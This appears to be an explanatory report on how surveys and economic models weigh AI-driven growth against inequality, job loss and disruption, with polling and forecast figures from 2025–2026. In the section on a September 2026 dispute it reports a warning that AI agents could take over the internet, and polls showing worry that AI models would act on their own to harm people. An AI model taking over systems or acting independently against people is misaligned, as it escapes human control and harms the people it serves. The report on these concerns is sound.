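# How the public weighs AI-driven growth against inequality and disruption

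## What does it mean to weigh growth against fairness, stability and meaning?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that used to require human thought, such as writing, coding or judging a loan application. If firms use it widely, a country may produce more with the same number of workers, and incomes may rise. But it may also push people out of their jobs, shift national income toward the owners of companies and computers, and take away work that people enjoyed. Governments can speed up adoption, slow it, or tax the gains and redistribute them, and each option involves a trade-off. Pollsters, political scientists and economists have tried to find out which losses the public would accept for which gains. Their findings depend a lot on how they ask, so the basic terms and main kinds of survey come before the results.

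### Growth, and what an average leaves out

Economic growth is the yearly rise in a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services it produces in a year. Economists usually state growth per person and after inflation, because more people or higher prices do not by themselves make anyone better off.

Small differences in the growth rate matter because growth compounds, with each year's rise applying to all the earlier rises as well. After *t* years at a yearly rate *g*, income is (1 + *g*)^*t* times its starting level. If two countries both start at $50,000 a person and one grows at 2% a year while the other grows at 3%, the gap between them after one year is only $500. After 25 years the slower country has about $82,000 a person and the faster one has $104,700, which is 28% more. After 50 years the faster country is 63% richer.

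These are averages, and the gain need not reach everyone. One way to see who gets it is the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for work rather than to owners of capital (companies, land, machines). Suppose workers take 60% of national income in the slower country. After 25 years, their total pay is higher in the faster country as long as they get more than 47% of its income, since 60 ÷ 1.28 is about 47. Workers as a group can therefore earn more even if their share shrinks, and somebody who still prefers the slower country in that case must be objecting to something other than low pay.

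People may object to AI-driven growth because it could increase inequality, the gap between people with high and low incomes or wealth. Some people would accept a lower average income to have income spread more evenly, and economists use the term "inequality aversion" for how much they would give up. People may also object to disruption, which includes job loss, forced changes of occupation and unstable incomes caused by a new technology. Two countries could reach the same income in 25 years even if one had mass layoffs in year three. Others may worry about losing the non-monetary value of work, such as company, a daily routine, skill, standing among neighbours or the sense of being useful. A laid-off worker can lose these even if the government fully replaces their wage.

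People also disagree about how much growth should count in economic policy. The growth-first view is that AI policy should mainly raise long-run economic growth. Post-growth views hold that rich countries should pursue wellbeing, equity and staying within ecological limits instead of GDP growth. Degrowth is the post-growth view that rich countries should deliberately reduce harmful and unnecessary production. O'Dell, Contu and Shreedhar's *Public support for degrowth policies and sufficiency behaviours in the United States* describes this reduction as planned and equitable. Agrowth is indifference to whether GDP grows.

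### Expecting, ranking and giving up

Polls on AI and the economy often mix forecasts, priorities and trade-offs. A bookkeeper might expect AI to speed up growth, say when asked what matters most that the government should protect jobs, and still vote for faster growth after learning that it would add $3,000 a year to her household's income and eliminate two jobs in every hundred. Her views and her vote don't contradict each other. Her forecast doesn't show what she wants, and her stated priority shows only what she cares about most. Her vote is the only one of the three that measures a trade-off, because it requires her to give up some of one good to get more of another.

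Support for a policy can fall sharply when a survey question mentions its downsides. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from January 2003, when 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule and 25% opposed it. When the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43% were in favour and 48% opposed. The first result alone would have overstated support for a war with heavy casualties. The question "Should AI be used to grow the economy?" has the same defect because it mentions no downsides.

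Answers to questions about values also partly reflect people's forecasts. Someone who opposes faster AI adoption may care little about growth, or may care a great deal about it but doubt that AI will deliver any. A survey can separate these two views only by stating the gains and losses, and only for respondents who believe what it states.

### One question asked five ways

Suppose a government is deciding whether to speed up the use of AI in offices, and a researcher wants to know what the public thinks.

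The simplest method is a plain poll item: "Do you agree or disagree that the government should speed up the use of AI to raise economic growth?" If the wording stays fixed, pollsters can use the percentage who agree to track opinion over time or compare groups, but it doesn't show what people would give up for growth. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation", and found strong support in every country. That finding is useful, but it doesn't show legislators whether people would want regulation if they had to give something up for it.

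A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between two goods, as in "Which should the government put first, faster growth from AI or protecting people's jobs?" The answers show which good respondents rank higher, but not how much of one they would give up for the other. Someone who would trade away only a tenth of a point of growth for job security gives the same answer as someone who would trade away all of it. The ranking also depends on how the options are worded. In January 2002, Pew Research Center asked whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy while 34% chose foreign policy. When "foreign policy" was replaced with "the war on terrorism", 33% chose domestic policy and 52% chose the war on terrorism. "Economic growth" and "higher living standards" would probably also get different levels of support when set against "jobs".

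In a vignette experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to read different versions of a short text. For example, half might read that the government's plan will raise average incomes by 5% within ten years, while the other half read the same text with one more sentence saying that two workers in every hundred will lose their jobs. Everybody then answers the same question about supporting the plan. Because the assignment is random, the groups are alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so any gap in support beyond chance is the effect of the extra sentence. Stantcheva (2022), in *How to Run Surveys*, counts it as one of the attractions of surveys that researchers can create their own controlled variation instead of waiting for it to occur.

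In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (2024), Magistro, Loewen and colleagues surveyed about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US in March 2022. One group read about a firm whose new technology would put up to 150 people out of work, which a veteran employee called devastating. Another read that some jobs would go, others would appear and prices could fall. On a scale from 1 to 5, the first group rated the fairness of the firm's decision 3.23 and the second 3.68. The texts caused this gap, but they differ in several ways at once (the alarmed employee, the new jobs, the lower prices), so we can't tell which differences mattered.

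A conjoint experiment can show how each feature of a plan affects people's views of it. The researcher breaks the plan into features, such as the number of jobs lost, the rise in average income and whether displaced workers get free retraining, and a computer sets each feature at random. Respondents see two such plans side by side and pick one, then repeat this several times. In some versions they rate each plan instead. Because the features vary independently, the researcher can take all the plans that offered retraining and work out how often people chose them. That figure is the marginal mean, the average result for all plans with a given feature, whatever their other features. Magistro and colleagues also ran a conjoint experiment, with another group of respondents, varying prices, jobs and wages. The marginal mean for fairness was 3.52 out of 5 when the product's price fell by half,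 against 3.19 when the price did not change.

In Magistro and colleagues' study, the conjoint group, who saw actual numbers, rated automation 3.37 on average, compared with 3.68 among people who had read only that there would be gains and losses. The researchers suggest that people who read the vague text relied on their own beliefs and imagined a better trade-off than the tables showed.

Conjoint results are easy to misread as the share of people who hold each preference. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, respondents chose between pairs of regulatory proposals, and those that put safety first beat those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points. This does not mean that 56% of people prefer safety and 44% prefer innovation. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, point out that such averages combine the direction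 of people's preferences with their strength, so the average can even run against the majority. Suppose 60 people in a hundred mildly favour retraining and 40 strongly oppose paying for it. When only one of two plans includes retraining, the 40 always reject that plan, while the 60 decide mostly on other grounds and choose it 55% of the time. The retraining plan is then chosen 33% of the time, although most people favour retraining.

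An average effect can also hide disagreement. If half the public wants a feature and half objects equally strongly, its average effect is zero, and *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns against concluding that such a feature does not matter. Many conjoint studies report a feature's effect relative to a baseline, and Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, found that the choice of baseline can make two groups look further apart, or closer together, than they are. If older workers rate plans without retraining at 3.0, younger workers rate them at 2.5, and both rate plans with it at 3.5, the effect of retraining is twice as large among the young, even though both groups like the retraining plans equally well. Leeper and colleagues therefore recommend comparing marginal means, the average ratings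 each group gives to plans with a particular feature, because these don't depend on a baseline.

Conjoint effects also do not show how much of one thing a person would trade for another. Among the 1,919 American job seekers whom Wang and colleagues surveyed, adding a human to an AI hiring decision raised the chance that people chose a system by 27 percentage points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. They caution that this comparison only puts the two effects on a common scale. It does not mean that any particular applicant would swap one for the other.

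For a rate of exchange economists usually turn to a discrete choice experiment. It is a close relative of the conjoint, and the two names often cover the same questionnaire. What usually sets it apart is a price that the respondent's own household would pay or receive, an option to leave things as they are, and a model of choice behind the analysis. A card for the invented plan might look like this:

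| | Plan A | Plan B | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who lose their jobs, per 100 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Change in your household's yearly income | +$1,000 | +$200 | $0 |

The model assumes that each person gives every option a score and picks the highest. The score has a visible part, which depends on the features on the card, and a random part, which stands for everything the researcher cannot see. If the visible part falls by 0.3 for each job lost per hundred workers and rises by 0.1 for each $100 of income, Plan A has a visible score of −1.5 + 1.0 = −0.5, Plan B has −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, and no change has 0. In the standard version (the logit model), the share of people who choose an option is *e* to the power of its visible score, divided by the sum of that quantity over all the options. Here 24% would choose A, 36% B and 40% no change.

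In a real study, the researcher works backwards from people's choices to find the weights that best reproduce them. Dividing one weight by another then gives the willingness to pay. With weights of 0.3 and 0.1, the result is 3 units of $100, so the typical respondent would forgo $300 a year to prevent one job loss per hundred workers. This is a full trade-off because it has an amount on each side. O'Dell and colleagues used cards of this kind with 1,012 Americans in 2022. Each card showed two policy packages alongside current policy. The price was an income-tax rise of 1%, 3% or 5%, tripled for households earning over $600,000.

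### Where the answers can go wrong

These surveys record stated preferences from people who don't have to pay the tax or lose the job they are asked about. Researchers call the gap between such answers and real behaviour hypothetical bias. When the question is about money, people usually overstate what they would pay, and several of the definitions collected in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) describe this overstatement. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) pooled earlier studies and found that several things reduce the bias, including the choice-experiment format and a follow-up question about how certain the respondent is. Researchers can check the remaining gap for an ordinary good by selling it, but they can't sell a national growth rate, so surveys about AI and growth mostly lack this check.

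Agree-disagree questions can give biased results because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. *Survey quality and acquiescence bias* describes experiments in which Hill and Roberts gave random groups opposite versions of the same yes-no questions. This tendency could raise estimates of how many people hold some conspiracy beliefs by more than 50%. Question order also affects answers. In October 2003, Pew found that 37% of Americans favoured legal agreements for same-sex couples, but 45% did when a question about same-sex marriage came just before.

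Another problem is that most survey experiments recruit from online panels that anyone can join for small rewards, and some members answer at random. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) put trap questions to 11,114 such respondents in the US in November 2024. Ten percent claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18% failed at least one trap. Across 13 questions, moving an answer to the top of the list raised its share by 7 points on average. The sample came from a marketplace run by Cint. Magistro and colleagues had recruited through the same company two years earlier. They removed duplicates and the fastest respondents, but Mercer reports that speed checks miss most bogus cases.

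Careless respondents can shift a plain percentage by several points in either direction. But in an experiment, random assignment spreads them evenly across the versions, so they mostly make the difference between versions look smaller than it is. Chatbots that fill in surveys are so far a lesser worry. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* puts their apparent share at 16% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and reports very little sign of them on most other platforms.

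## Would faster growth from AI bring more inequality and disruption?

In economic theory, a country does not necessarily have to choose between AI-driven growth and equality, though a survey question that sets one against the other implies that it does. Faster growth can raise most people's pay or leave it unchanged, depending on how much extra output AI brings, what work remains for people and who owns the machines.

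### How GDP can rise while pay stands still

Most jobs consist of many tasks. An insurance clerk reads claims, checks them against the policy, phones customers and settles disputes. Once AI can read and check claims more cheaply than a clerk, the firm has a reason to give those tasks to software. Output per worker then rises, because the firm can process more claims with the same staff or the same number with fewer staff. But some of the money that used to pay clerks goes to the software company and the owners of its data centres, or stays in the firm as profit, so workers' share of income can fall.

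DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury, describes two opposing effects on jobs. AI can replace workers whose tasks it can do, and it can also make workers more productive, which gives firms a reason to hire. What happens to pay follows from a simple identity:

average pay = output per worker × labour share

In a country where 100 workers produce $10 million a year and the labour share is 60%, average pay is $60,000 and the owners of capital receive $4 million. If AI raised output by 20%, to $12 million, while the labour share fell to 50%, average pay would still be $60,000, but the owners' income would rise by half, to $6 million.

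The same rise in output can also lift pay. If firms have to compete for customers, they may pass on some of their savings as lower prices. If workers spend 30% of their pay on things that AI makes 20% cheaper, their usual shopping costs 6% less, and an unchanged $60,000 buys what $63,800 bought before. Pay can rise further if new tasks appear, such as auditing the software's decisions or handling complicated claims that nobody had time for. If these tasks keep the labour share at 58%, average pay reaches $69,600.

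| Outcome (at the original prices) | Output | Labour share | Average pay | Income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10m | 60% | $60,000 | $4.0m |
| Owners keep the whole gain | $12m | 50% | $60,000 | $6.0m |
| Prices fall | $12m | 53% | $63,800 | $5.6m |
| New tasks appear | $12m | 58% | $69,600 | $5.0m |

Even when pay rises, the owners' income rises faster. In the last row, it rises by 26%, compared with 16% for workers, so workers are better off but inequality still grows, unless the workers are also the owners. The averages also assume that all 100 people still have jobs. A clerk who spends a year looking for one of the new tasks would not benefit during that year.

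Slower growth would not necessarily protect workers. If AI had pushed the labour share down to 50% but raised output by only 5%, average pay would have fallen to $52,500. Estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ enough for this to matter. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier estimates, which range from about 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year (the economist Daron Acemoglu) to between 0.5 and 1.3 points (Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel). Acemoglu also thinks it most plausible that productivity will rise while the labour share falls, which would be bad for pay if the productivity gain is as small as he estimates.

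### What changes when AI can do every task

A fall in labour's share of income raises inequality because capital is distributed much less equally than the ability to work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) illustrates this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

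Their model, published in September 2026, asks how AI changes the division of income if governments do nothing. Production needs physical capital (buildings, machines, computer chips, robots) and instructions for running it, which come from human thinking, *H*, or from AI. The two combine into a total *S*:

*S* = (β*H*^ω + (1 − β)*AI*^ω)^(1/ω)

β is the weight on human thinking, and ω measures how easily AI can replace it. The work requires both human thinking and AI if ω is negative, but AI can do it alone if ω is between 0 and 1.

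People's share of the income paid for instructions can depend heavily on ω. Suppose that human and AI inputs have equal weights, start at the same size and earn what they contribute, so people and AI each receive half of that income. If the amount of AI then grows tenfold, people's share rises to 91% with ω = −1, because human thinking has become the scarce input. With ω = 0.5, it drops to 24%.

Growiec and colleagues describe three stages. While AI is only a tool that people use, human thinking limits production and keeps its value. Inequality rises at first because few people own AI, then falls back towards its earlier level.

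With partial automation, AI does some essential tasks on its own and people move to the rest. Output grows much more than when AI is just a tool. But the tasks that still need people limit output, so a growing share of spending goes to those tasks and the people doing them are paid well. Inequality may stay high for longer, but it eventually falls back too.

Full automation breaks this pattern. Growiec and colleagues call AI "transformative" when it can do every economically valuable task better than people. Human work then no longer limits growth, which probably accelerates, and the labour share of income tends towards zero. Income goes instead to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots, because that capital is still scarce while AI software is easy to copy. The distribution of income therefore comes to match the distribution of that capital.

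Taxes or wider ownership would change this. In the example above where owners keep the whole gain, a 20% tax on their $6 million would fund a payment of $12,000 a year to each worker. Growiec and colleagues favour sharing out capital or taxing its income to fund equal payments. They expect a tax on AI services to reduce inequality at first, but to have less effect as software's share of income shrinks.

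The model has no timescale, so the return to lower inequality under partial automation could take years or generations. It also assumes that each kind of capital stays as concentrated as it is now. It predicts shares of income rather than pay, and pay could hold up if output grew fast enough. The outcome is worse in Anton Korinek's 2024 model, which Karger and colleagues summarise. In it, productivity grows by more than 18% a year, but wages collapse unless governments redistribute.

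### What economists forecast

Karger and colleagues asked people to put numbers on these possibilities for the United States. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Paid respondents spent an average of eight hours on the questionnaire, which also asked which policies they supported.

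Each respondent forecast the economy under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. In the slow one, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance coding jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all the coding jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenarios cover only AI's abilities, so respondents had to judge how quickly firms would adopt it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

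The table gives the economists' median forecasts for 2050, with growth averaged over 2045–2049. The ranges in parentheses cover the middle half of their answers.

| | Recent figure | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year | 2.4% | 2.0% (1.6–2.5) | 2.8% (2.2–3.3) | 3.5% (3.0–4.5) |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 59.2% (57.1–60.6) | 57.0% (55.0–60.4) | 55.0% (50.0–60.0) |
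| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 73.1% (72.0–75.0) | 75.0% (74.0–79.4) | 80.0% (74.2–82.0) |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $91,864 | $95,142 | $100,000 |

In these forecasts, economists expect faster AI progress to bring more growth, fewer people in the labour force and more concentrated wealth. By 2030, they expect the richest tenth to own 72% of wealth in the slow scenario and 75% in the rapid one. They don't expect the median household to become poorer, though, and they expect it to do best under rapid progress.

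Economists expect the median household to get only a small share of the gain from rapid AI progress. Karger and colleagues calculate that GDP in 2050 would be 25% larger in the rapid scenario than in the economists' overall forecast, which allows for all three scenarios, but median household income would be only 7% higher. Under rapid progress, the AI specialists forecast faster growth than the economists do (5.3% a year against 3.5%) but a lower median household income ($95,000 against $100,000). The economists also expect average life satisfaction in 2050 to be slightly lower in the rapid scenario (6.5 out of 10) than in the slow one (6.7).

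Ageing would shrink the labour force even without AI. Karger and colleagues treat the slow scenario as a rough picture of what would happen without much displacement by AI. The gap between the slow and rapid scenarios is 4.2 percentage points, or around 10 million people. Economists expect unemployment of only 6% even under rapid progress, so most of these people would have stopped looking for work. The figure does not separate those who gave up from those who could afford to retire early, and the two groups would feel very differently about the change.

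The economists are also unsure of their own forecasts. Karger and colleagues pooled each economist's range of possible outcomes for the rapid scenario and found about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labour force in 2050. Little of the disagreement came from different views about the speed of AI progress. For labour force participation in 2050, those views accounted for 0.2% of the total variation in the forecasts, while disagreement about what would happen at a given level of AI accounted for 40%. Most of the rest was individual economists' own uncertainty. Some of the disagreement may come from respondents picturing the same scenario differently, but better predictions of AI's abilities would still leave most of the disagreement about growth and inequality unresolved.

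These forecasts come from a small, self-selected group, as only 147 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted finished the survey. The researchers also suspect that respondents stayed too close to past trends because the questionnaire displayed historical data prominently. Views on AI may have changed too. In a separate panel surveyed in February and early March 2026, the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey.

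### What has happened to jobs so far

The most detailed evidence comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6%. Employment in the group most exposed to AI grew by about 4%, so there was no sign of mass job loss.

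Among 22- to 25-year-olds, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same gap was 15% in July 2025. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and base pay hardly changed. Employment fell in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, but held steady or grew where AI mainly assists workers.

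A 19% gap does not mean that AI destroyed 19% of these jobs. Suppose two groups of occupations each employ 100 young people, and one person moves from the first group to the second. The counts become 99 and 101, a gap of about 2%, although nobody is out of work. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at the ADP firms fell by only about 2%, though employment in every older age group grew.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and say they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. In a summary of the study, they note that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and that it remains when they leave out technology firms. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data.

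Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France article by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. However, fewer contracts also ended, and total employment did not clearly differ between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. In Denmark, according to Karger and colleagues, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in early-career employment, but it was not strongly linked to whether a firm had adopted generative AI.

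Statistics Canada was more sceptical, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics (2026), *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. A general slump in hiring would produce that pattern, and researchers who looked only at exposed jobs could mistake the slump for an effect of AI.

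Firms' expectations also differ. In a euro-area survey published by the Banque de France (2026) in May, manufacturing and service firms that used AI more heavily tended to expect faster employment growth. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed some 7,000 French firms between February and April and found that two-thirds used generative AI, but only 31% of those users had seen productivity gains. The firms expected larger gains and a moderate reduction in jobs over the next three years, and they did not plan to cut prices significantly. If these firms are right, workers cannot count on sharing the gains through lower prices, and how they fare will depend largely on whether new tasks appear.

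This evidence comes from the early stages of adoption, and most of it measures jobs, whereas the trade-off also involves output, pay and income from capital. DG Trésor concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest. Even a clear answer for today's partial automation would not carry over to full automation, where the model of Growiec and colleagues predicts a different outcome. They cite one study that looks directly at the division of income, in which Minniti and colleagues (2025) found that AI development lowers the labour share across European regions. This finding supports the first step of the mechanism but does not show what happens to pay.

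## What do people expect from AI, and do they want it slowed?

The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed expect AI to bring faster growth and fewer people in the labour force, and many Americans seem to expect much the same. Whether Americans want AI slowed down is a separate question, which became a political issue in September 2026, when the heads of the largest AI companies called for a slower pace and the US president disagreed.

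### Growth without jobs

In October 2026 the news outlet Axios and the polling company CivicScience launched a monthly index of American opinion on AI. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the first results, from more than 7,300 adults who answered online between 1 and 26 October. Four of the six items ask how AI will affect the economy, jobs, society and quality of life, and the other two ask whether respondents support developing AI and building data centres. Each item's net score is the percentage of positive answers minus the percentage of negative ones. The statement "AI will lead to faster economic growth" scored +10, the only positive score, and the item on creating more jobs scored −30.4.

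Net scores leave out how many people are undecided. A score of +10 could mean 55% against 45%, or 30% against 20% with half the sample unsure. Net scores also don't show how many people hold both beliefs, so the claim that "Americans expect a jobless boom" may describe a majority or a fairly small group. Someone who doubts that AI will create jobs may expect no change rather than losses.

Other polls in 2026 also found more pessimists than optimists about AI's effect on the economy. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports an April Fox News poll in which 42% of American voters said AI hurts the national economy and 27% said it helps. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports an Economist/YouGov poll in which 45% expected a negative effect on the US economy, 17% a positive one and 24% an equal mix. Wording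 probably explains much of the conflict with the Axios index. "Economic growth" refers to rising output, while "the economy" may also bring to mind jobs, prices and household finances. Someone who expects output to rise and jobs to disappear could be positive about growth and negative about the economy. Differences in the polls' dates and samples may also contribute.

Pollsters get more consistent answers about jobs. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* asked what AI will lead to in the US over the next 20 years. In June 2026, 71% said fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024. The share who said more jobs stayed at 5%, while the shares who expected little difference or weren't sure both shrank. The 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, so the seven-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The question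 doesn't measure the size of the expected loss, so someone who thinks AI will remove 1% of jobs by 2046 gives the same answer as someone who expects it to remove half.

British expectations are similar. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports an Opinium survey of 2,000 UK adults, run from 16 to 29 April, with separate samples of students, young people and employers. Among the general public, 57% thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates and lead to widespread unemployment, while 17% thought it would create at least as many jobs as it destroys. Half thought widespread job losses from AI would do more economic damage than an ordinary recession, because better AI would take more jobs before workers could recover. Employers were more hopeful, with 48% expecting AI to create at least as many jobs as it destroys, but 22% of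 employers had already cut roles or reduced hiring because of AI.

People worry less about their own jobs than about the wider economy. In the same survey, 69% of workers were worried about the economic impact of AI job losses, but 55% were not worried about AI replacing their own job. In a YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist*, conducted between 29 May and 1 June, 38% of Americans expected AI to affect their lives only a little or not at all. So people who want workers protected from AI may be thinking more of their children, or of the labour market as a whole, than of their own pay.

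Many people also doubt that they would share in the growth. In Britain, 65% of the public and 58% of employers expected AI's economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. Only 7% of the public thought society would share them fairly. People who expect this may very much want higher incomes and still see little reason to put up with disruption.

### Who is more hopeful

Expectations of AI differ most between countries. GZERO Media (2026) reports a June survey in which the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. The United States and Canada had the most negative balance of opinion on whether AI would make society better or worse, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria had the most positive balance, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. People in those countries often link their optimism to growth and wider access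 to opportunities, while the fear of losing office and entry-level jobs is especially strong in rich countries.

One plausible reason is that countries with fewer office jobs have fewer to lose, and more to gain from cheap advice, teaching or translation. Sampling may also play a part, since surveys in poorer countries often miss people without internet access, who may see AI differently. Findings that "the public" wants AI slowed usually come from rich countries, and most of the detailed polling comes from one of them.

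Within countries, worry about jobs doesn't follow income neatly. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, which covers an Economist/YouGov poll from May 2026, reports that 56% of Americans in households earning under $50,000 a year worry about job displacement, compared with 47% in better-off households. In the King's College London survey, however, British graduates worried more about their own jobs than non-graduates did, by 45% to 34%. Both findings make sense, as poorer households have less to fall back on if a job goes, while graduates do more of the writing and analysis that language models can do.

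British women were less likely than men to agree that AI is positive for humanity (18% vs. 30%). University students were more positive than the general public (43% vs. 24%), but also more likely to expect AI to destroy jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest (34% vs. 22%).

Using AI doesn't seem to make people less worried about it. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 27% of Americans had never used AI tools, down from 33% in April 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share telling Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 50% to 52%. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that in August, 48% of Americans who use AI every day were worried about it, compared with half of all adults.

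### The September 2026 dispute

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that companies must slow the development of the most capable models. He warned that AI agents could take over the entire internet, possibly within six months. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace. Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

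The proposals were milder than a halt. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes Amodei's plan, under which AI companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, with offices and company laptops, and agree on common safety standards with government help. Amodei also ranked possible international agreements from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; testing models before release; a speed limit on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves; and a limit on the overall pace of development. Altman said that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and other safety work have significant costs.

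President Donald Trump rejected the idea the next day. He accepted that AI needed some regulation, without giving details, but said he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He challenged the companies to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, their appeal was a bid for rules that would favour them. Amodei had conceded part of the China argument, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows.

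Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that the plan would let a handful of powerful companies from one country decide how fast the technology should advance. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, called the necessary cooperation between countries "highly unrealistic". *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that other technology leaders disliked the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further than Amodei, with a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI.

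This dispute was mainly about safety and China, with little discussion of jobs or inequality. The proposed slowdown might do little for either in the short run. It would delay the next generation of models, but firms could keep adopting existing ones, which may matter more for an insurance clerk's job.

### What people mean by "too fast"

Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before the company leaders spoke up. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* found that 63% said so, while 2% said it was moving too slowly, 19% said the pace was about right and 16% weren't sure. Two weeks after Amodei's essay, between 24 and 28 September, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 people a similar question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults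 said AI in the US was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, while about a quarter were content with the pace, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The two questions differ slightly, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little sign that the dispute changed many people's views on the pace.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were optimistic about scientific advances from AI and concerned about jobs.

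People have many reasons for saying AI is moving "too fast", and the question doesn't mention growth, so the answer doesn't show that they oppose growth. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, gave the Associated Press two reasons (*64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, Fortune, 2026). He pictured self-driving trucks running day and night on the motorway and taking his job, and he brought up *The Terminator*, a film about machines that turn on people. Others distrust the companies. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Some are angry about data centres, which take up farmland and water and can push up electricity bills.

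These people would want different policies. Someone who fears losing control of AI might be happy with rapid growth from systems that had passed strict tests, but those tests wouldn't protect the job of a truck driver whose employer buys safe self-driving trucks. The driver might prefer slower adoption, or a guarantee of another job at the same pay.

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults also said that keeping AI under human control should be extremely or very important in the government's approach to AI, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Most gave this rating to growing the US economy and to limiting environmental harm. About half gave it to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Since 64% think AI is moving too fast and more than half rate economic growth as highly important, at least 14% of adults must hold both views, and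 the actual share is probably much larger. Respondents could rate every goal as very important, so the ratings don't show which one they would give up first.

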